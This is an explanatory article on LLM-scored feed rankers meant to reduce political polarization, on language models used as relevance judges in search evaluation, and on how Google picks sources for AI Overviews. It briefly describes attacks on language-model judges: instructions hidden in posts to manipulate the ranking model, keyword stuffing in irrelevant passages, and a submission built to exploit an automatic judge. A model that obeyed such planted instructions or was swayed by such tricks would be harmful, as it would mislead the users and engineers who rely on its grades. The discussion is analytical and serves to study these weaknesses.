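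These results describe only people who stayed in the study and used social media on a desktop computer. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, so many participants probably saw the ordinary ranking for much of the day. That would make the measured effects smaller than if their phone feeds had changed too. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though people dropped out at about the same rate with and without the new rankers.

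### What the thermometer and the classifiers miss

Researchers want less polarization because they worry that it leads to harms such as political violence or a party refusing to give up power. Ratings on the feeling thermometer, a proxy for that danger, changed in all of these studies. On more direct measures, Jia and colleagues found no change in support for undemocratic practices, and Stray and colleagues found none in support for violence. Such support may be harder to shift than a thermometer rating, especially if few people hold it to begin with. But Stray and colleagues also cite research that finds little connection between dislike of the other party and support for violence or for breaking democratic norms. If that research is right, a feed could keep improving thermometer scores without making democracy any safer.

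Google's Perspective tool includes a classifier for nuance, which did about as well in tests as those for reasoning and curiosity. Stray and colleagues removed it from their rankers because it mostly measured comment length. The test scores hadn't revealed this, perhaps because longer comments in the test data also tended to be more nuanced. Their Diverse Approval ranker used a language model to predict what average partisans from both parties would like, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from people on both sides. The team didn't systematically check the model's predictions.

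Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger may be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is part of politics. A classifier that counts name-calling and emotion can't tell whether the anger is justified. The researchers suggest balancing several values, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh a protester's message against a small gain in warmth between parties.

### When authors adapt

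Stray and colleagues argue that the effects they found could last, because users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months and the experiment ran longer than that. This is reasonable evidence about readers' habits, but not about how people who write posts would respond, because a few thousand scattered readers are too few for a politician or publisher to notice.

The researchers expect the effect to be stronger if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because people would adapt their posts to it. Publishers and political parties said they had become more negative to suit Facebook's 2018 formula, so a formula that rewards compassion might make them kinder. Some gaming would be welcome, since readers see fewer insults even if a politician stops insulting opponents only to get a better score.

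The easiest way to improve a post's score may be to change only its tone. For example, under the rules for undemocratic practices, an author could remove the insults and exaggeration from a post but keep its demand to throw out an election result. Authors could also make up personal stories, which two of the five rankers reward. Jia and colleagues warn of a more direct attack, in which someone hides instructions to the language model in a post.

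A platform would also select more strongly than the experiments did, because it could apply the same score to millions of posts. The rankers that only changed the order chose among roughly 50 posts that the platform had already picked. If value and error contribute equally to a post's score, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, the top post out of 50 has an average error of about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 for the top post out of a million. If classifiers occasionally make huge mistakes, most of the top posts in a large pool could be there because of those mistakes.

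### Letting users choose the values

In all of these experiments, researchers decided which values counted, but Kolluri and colleagues let users choose. According to Chan and colleagues, their system uses language-model classifiers to let people re-rank their feeds in real time by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

If the system combines these values in a weighted sum, a value has no effect unless the user gives it a weight. Users control only the weights, not how the classifiers identify a value such as wisdom in a post.

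Many people would struggle to set 78 weights, or even to describe a good feed in their own words. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the *articulation gap* in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. For example, someone who asks for a funny feed may not think about how much sarcasm they can stand until they have seen too much of it.

One system starts with an interview, in which a language model asks the user what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and which qualities make a post useful or unwelcome. The model also suggests examples and points out cases the user hasn't considered. The interview produces a written description, which a language model uses to filter and rank posts from Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds.

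In one study, 400 people first wrote a description without help. Some then had the interview, while others got similar instructions and revised the description themselves. Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the earlier feed and 23% were neutral. In the group without the interview, preferences were almost evenly split, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. The benefit was greatest for people whose first descriptions had left out their particular tastes.

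These systems let users state their preferences better than a yes or no for each post would, but like other stated preferences, the answers leave out everyone except the user. Less political hostility also benefits people who don't use the feed, so users can easily leave the work of reducing it to others. People might also reject some changes that seem to help. Add News, for example, reduced polarization, but participants reported worse experiences with it.

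### Whether a platform should steer politics

If a company scores posts for anti-democratic attitudes, it decides what counts as anti-democratic. One of the eight variables is biased judgement of political facts, measured by a survey item on whether a president was lawfully elected. A platform that ranks such posts lower before an election is trying to change how voters feel about the parties, and it may reduce one party's reach more than the other's. Jia and colleagues concede that their method doesn't settle who should choose the values, and that bad actors could use it for their own values.

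Researchers who score posts for social values reply that feeds already favour some values, even if nobody chose them. Experiments on X support this. Engagement ranking selected angrier political tweets than a chronological feed did, and turning it on moved some users' opinions to the right. A company that knows this and keeps engagement ranking has also made a political choice.

The reply shows that keeping engagement ranking isn't neutral, but not that a company should pick political attitudes to discourage. In the first experiment by Jia and colleagues, a chronological feed produced nearly the same warmth without anyone judging a post's politics. But Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 contained more material from untrustworthy sources.

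Piccardi and colleagues describe their approach as bipartisan because they found no significant difference between its effects on Democratic and Republican readers. Authors from one party could still lose more reach than authors from the other, and a platform would have to measure that separately. People would still disagree about the result. If one party's politicians lost more reach because they threatened opponents more often, their supporters might call the scoring biased, while their opponents might defend it as accurate.

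Readers also can't object to a change they don't notice. In the study of X, 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience. When Jia and colleagues hid posts behind visible warnings, participants saw a greater threat to free speech than in any other version of the feed. Moving the same posts down or replacing them raised no such concern, though a replaced post is harder to find than one behind a warning. A platform therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as agreement to the ranking without first telling people what it is lowering and why.

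## How language models judge relevance and quality

The feed experiments used language models to grade posts for social values. Search engineers use them to grade relevance, which people used to do. The model gets a query, a page and guidelines like those human raters follow, and returns a grade. Engineers can use the grades to train or test a ranker, or to sort the results directly.

Human grading is slow and expensive. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a yearly evaluation of search systems called TREC. Grading for a typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024). Microsoft has reportedly used language models alongside expert human labellers for Bing since late 2022 (Balog, Metzler and Qin, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, 2025).

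### How the wording defines quality

Balog and colleagues tested rankers with instructions such as "Does the passage answer the query?" A language model calculates a number for every word it could write next, and the ranker uses the number for "Yes" as the passage's score, so designers don't need to choose signals or weights.

People who use a language model to rank passages must choose the wording of its instruction, and that wording can affect the ranking. Suppose the instruction is to rank passages by how well they answer the query, and someone asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol with a certain painkiller. Passage A falsely says that it is perfectly safe. Passage B, from a hospital, explains that the risk depends on the dose and the patient's liver. A model that follows the instruction literally should prefer A because it answers the query more directly. The model may recognize the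 false claim and mark A down, but only because of its training, since the instruction doesn't mention truth. Accuracy therefore counts only as far as the model treats it as part of answering.

Adding "accurately" to the prompt would help with facts in the model's training data, but less with last week's news. Adding "from a reliable source" would do little if the prompt includes only the passage's text and not the site it came from.

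Another method is to give the model two passages and ask which is "more relevant to the query". A passage's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 comparisons. The instruction doesn't define "relevant", so the scores depend on how the model interprets the word.

For evaluation, researchers often use UMBRELA, an open-source program that has a language model grade passages from 0 to 3. Earlier work had found that the choice of model and instructions affects the grades, so *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, tested several combinations of the two. Balog and colleagues cite an experiment in which models graded documents in batches, and the relevance of earlier documents influenced the grades of later ones.

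### Agreement on documents and on systems

Researchers usually measure agreement on single documents with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a model each call 30% of pages relevant, they will agree on 58% of pages by chance. If they agree on 77%, they beat chance by 19 percentage points out of a possible 42, which gives a kappa of 0.45. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas from about 0.20 to 0.45 between language models and human assessors, with better agreement when the four relevance grades are merged into two. In tests by Balog and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.27 and 0.23 on two collections with four grades, and 0.46 and 0.37 with two grades. The smallest Gemini model did no better than chance.

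Human assessors don't always agree with each other. According to research that Balog and colleagues summarize, large models agree with assessors on yes-or-no labels about as often as assessors agree with each other. On a graded scale, only the largest commercial models match that rate of agreement.

Engineers mostly want to know which of two systems is better, and errors on single documents can average out over many queries. Researchers measure how well a model's ranking of systems matches the human ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites values of 0.8 and higher, which means at most one pair in ten changes order when a model replaces human judges. But in one set of experiments, tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which means about 47 of their 190 pairs were in the wrong order.

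Language models are least reliable as judges when they compare a search company's current system with a slightly changed version. Companies make this comparison more often than the easy one between an excellent system and a bad one.

Agreement between model and human labels also depends on the metric. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that the two sets of labels ranked systems similarly by NDCG and by the position of the first relevant result, but not by precision (the share of the top ten results that are relevant) or recall (the share of all relevant pages that appear in the top ten).

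### When the ranker and the judge are both language models

Balog and colleagues tested whether language models acting as judges favour rankers that are also language models. They used 97 queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 collections, for which people had already graded passages. BM25, an older method based on matching words, retrieved 100 passages per query, and each ranker reordered the same 100. The researchers also built reference rankings by sorting the passages by their human grades, then deliberately made some of these rankings worse. The table gives NDCG for the top ten results in the 2019 collection.

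| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained language-model ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Reference ranking | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Reference ranking with top and bottom results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

The model judge was more lenient than people. In a separate sample with equal numbers of passages at each human grade, it graded many irrelevant passages as partially relevant, though it didn't give too many top grades.

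The reference ranking scored 0.145 higher than the best language-model ranker when humans graded the results, but 0.083 lower when Gemini graded them. Balog and colleagues call this a significant bias towards rankers based on language models.

The reference ranking, however, was built from human grades, so any judge that disagreed with people about some passages would lower its score. BM25 provides another comparison because it uses neither human grades nor a language model. RankT5 beat BM25 by 0.225 with human grades and by 0.204 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's, which shows no favouritism, although scores close to 1 leave little room for a larger gap. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was the judge, the ranker based on the same model beat BM25 by 0.272, compared with 0.241 with human grades. The 2020 collection shows a similar increase. The evidence that judges and rankers make similar judgements is therefore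 stronger than the evidence that a judge favours every language-model ranker.

The language models also missed small differences. According to human grades, all six reference rankings differed significantly from one another, but Gemini 1.5 Pro put 3 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order for 2019 and 1 of 15 for 2020. Across all 14 rankings, it got 42 of 91 pairs wrong for 2019, nearly as many as random guessing would.

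Some earlier studies found that language models prefer text from models like themselves, but Balog and colleagues found no preference for machine-written text in the model judge they tested. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly lower grades, if anything, and using them in the reference ranking didn't change its score significantly. The test used only one rewriter and one judge, and rewriting a human passage keeps its facts, so the result may not apply to articles a model writes from scratch.

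### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff argues that researchers shouldn't use a language model's grades as the answer key when testing a ranker. The ranker and the model judging it both predict which pages are relevant, so researchers would be comparing two sets of predictions and treating one as the truth. The two jobs are similar enough that *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) uses existing re-rankers as judges.

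When a test scores rankings against a language model's grades, no ranking can score higher than one that follows those grades exactly. If a new ranker moves an excellent page to the top but the model gave that page a 0, the ranker's score falls. The test therefore can't show that any ranker is better than the model.

Suppose someone asks why onions make people cry. Page A is a chemist's clear explanation that uses different words from the query. Page B is a decent summary, and page C repeats the query's words without answering it. The correct grades are 3, 2 and 0, but the judge gives too much weight to matching words and grades the pages 1, 2 and 3. The old ranker uses the same model as the judge, while the new ranker puts the pages in the correct order.

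| Ranker | Order | NDCG with correct grades | NDCG with the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | C, B, A | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| New | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.68 |

If the judge makes this mistake on one query in ten and both rankers get full marks on the rest, the new ranker is 0.04 better on average but appears 0.03 worse, so an engineer who trusted the test would keep the old one.

Soboroff accepts that human answer keys also limit the performance a benchmark can measure, and he considers "super-human" scores on such benchmarks to be measurement error. But he thinks human judgment is the right ideal for a system that serves people, and he expects that the model used to make the answer key will also be part of the systems being tested.

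In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues tried making an answer key without anyone judging the pages. They took random pages from the competing systems' results and labelled them relevant. Measured against this key, the best systems looked like the worst. Soboroff later described the test as a popularity contest, because it rewarded systems for finding the same pages as the others, while the best systems did well by finding pages the others missed.

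How much the ceiling matters in practice depends on whether the ranker and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge correctly labels 80% of pages as relevant or irrelevant, and a ranker gets a share q of them right, with errors that are independent of the judge's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

Suppose a language model judge is right 80% of the time about whether a result is relevant, and rankers are scored by how often they agree with it. If their mistakes are independent of the judge's, a ranker that is right 70% of the time scores 0.62, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.74. The scores put these two rankers in the right order, even though the better one is more accurate than the judge. But a ranker that makes exactly the same mistakes as the judge scores 1.00, although it is right only 80% of the time.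 Using the same model as ranker and judge creates this problem, and training a ranker on the judge's labels can create it too.

Soboroff allows some exceptions. A model can make the answer key if it has more information than the systems under test, for instance because engineers trained it on human grades for the same queries. A model's labels may also be useful as rough training data or to help catch human assessors' mistakes.

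### The case for model judges

Supporters of model judges compare them with the human grading that companies can buy. Thomas and colleagues reported that at Bing, model labels "proved more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff" and cost far less. They measured accuracy against feedback from real searchers and chose the prompt whose labels best matched that feedback. Trained assessors still check the labels regularly.

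This partly answers Soboroff, because the standard comes from searchers, not the model. However, Microsoft assessed its own system with private data, so outsiders can't check how well the feedback represents what searchers needed.

Upadhyay and colleagues found that the automatic judge UMBRELA and human assessors ranked systems in a similar order in a 2024 TREC task. Having people edit the model's suggested grades had no obvious benefit over using the model alone. Clarke and Dietz objected that the agreement was weak among the best systems. They also pointed out that a submission built to exploit the automatic judge ranked fifth with UMBRELA's grades but 28th with human ones.

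Balog and colleagues favour using models to save assessors' time rather than to replace them, and consider tests with real users the most faithful evaluation. *LLMs as Assessors* describes one arrangement in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and people grade the rest. This would save the most labour on easy pages, but people would never see the model's confident mistakes.

### Choosing sources for AI answers

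A searcher may read only the summary in Google's AI Overviews. A publisher then needs Google to use and cite its page in that summary, and a high position in the search results may not be enough.

Google explained how it chooses these links in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which it published on 24 November 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* reproduces the process:

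1. Google's ordinary ranking finds results for the query. The system checks that they are relevant and gives snippets from them to a language model.
2. The model may run related searches, which Google calls *query fan-out*. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, Google's guide for site owners gives "best herbicides for lawns" as an example.
3. The model writes an answer from what it found, and the system links to pages that support it.
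4. To choose which links to show, the system balances relevance and quality signals from ordinary search with a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

Before showing an answer, the system checks the claims in it against web pages and other data. It is designed to hold back answers that could be unsafe or that lack a reliable consensus. Human evaluators check samples of answers and links before Google launches significant changes to the models.

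Google does not say how much each factor counts in the last step. The older signals still matter because they determine much of the text the model receives. But an excellent page can now go uncited if it supports nothing in the answer.

### Which sources Google cites

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run from the United States in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Half of the overviews cited eight sources or more. YouTube received the most citations (5.5%), followed by Wikipedia (4.4%).

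Xu and colleagues scored sites from 0 to 1 with an index that combines credibility ratings from experts and the public. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, and all first-page links averaged 0.61. But half of the first-page links led to platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, and searchers look mostly at the top of the page. In a query-by-query comparison, the first result averaged 0.78 and the overview's sources 0.74. The index covered only 60% of the overviews' links and 49% of the first-page links. An earlier audit, which used fixed queries and broader credibility categories, found the overviews' sources less credible than ordinary results.

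In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, Google says overviews contain information "backed up by top web results". On average, 31.5% of the sites an overview cited appeared among the first five results, and 29.8% did not appear on the first page. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for overviews differently from how it selects ordinary results. Query fan-out may explain part of the difference, because a page missing from the results for the original question could rank first for a related one.

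### Whether the sources support the text

The same study split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, at least in general terms. They didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. Every claim had support in 42% of the overviews, and fewer than half did in 2.7%.

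The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers couldn't read most social media posts and videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the program read them.

The checker was itself a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each of five labels, and agreed with 98. This agreement is much higher than in the relevance studies, perhaps because it is easier to judge whether a page contains a claim than how useful the page is. But only 20 of the reviewed verdicts were "clearly supported", too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent among the 82,933 claims with that label.

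A cited page can support a false claim, since the page itself can be wrong. The credibility of sources was largely unrelated to how faithfully they were summarized. Health overviews had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%.

### How publishers adapt

Many publishers now write for language models as well as readers. Search Engine Journal's *Google's New Documentation Shows How AI Search Ranks Web Pages* advises them to give every subtopic a passage that explains it clearly, because Google may base an answer on such passages. The article includes no measurements of whether this works.

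Google's guide says site owners don't need to break pages into small pieces, rewrite them for AI or add special files for language models. Google warns that making a separate page for every possible fan-out query to manipulate the answers violates its spam policy. It recommends "non-commodity" content, such as a homebuyer's account of skipping an inspection rather than a list of seven tips. But publishers can invent personal stories, as the fake product reviewers at *Sports Illustrated* showed.

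Keyword stuffing, an old trick for fooling search engines, can also fool language models that judge relevance. In an experiment that Balog and colleagues describe, researchers inserted the words of a query at random places in irrelevant passages, and most of the models they tested became more likely to call some of those passages relevant. This doesn't prove that it works on Google, which also uses spam filters and signals from outside the page.

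A publisher cited in an AI overview may still get few visitors. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Google says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click rate there than in search overall. Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* describes an independent check of ten sites that found a combined click rate of 2.7% for AI features and 7.1% for web search. Both can be true because Google counts every site equally, while the check gave more weight to sites that appeared more often.

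In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google announced a test of a setting that lets publishers remove their sites from its AI features without affecting their ordinary ranking. A site that opts out loses its links in the overviews, but an overview can still appear above its ordinary result if Google finds the same facts elsewhere. The setting therefore protects publishers most when nobody else has their information.
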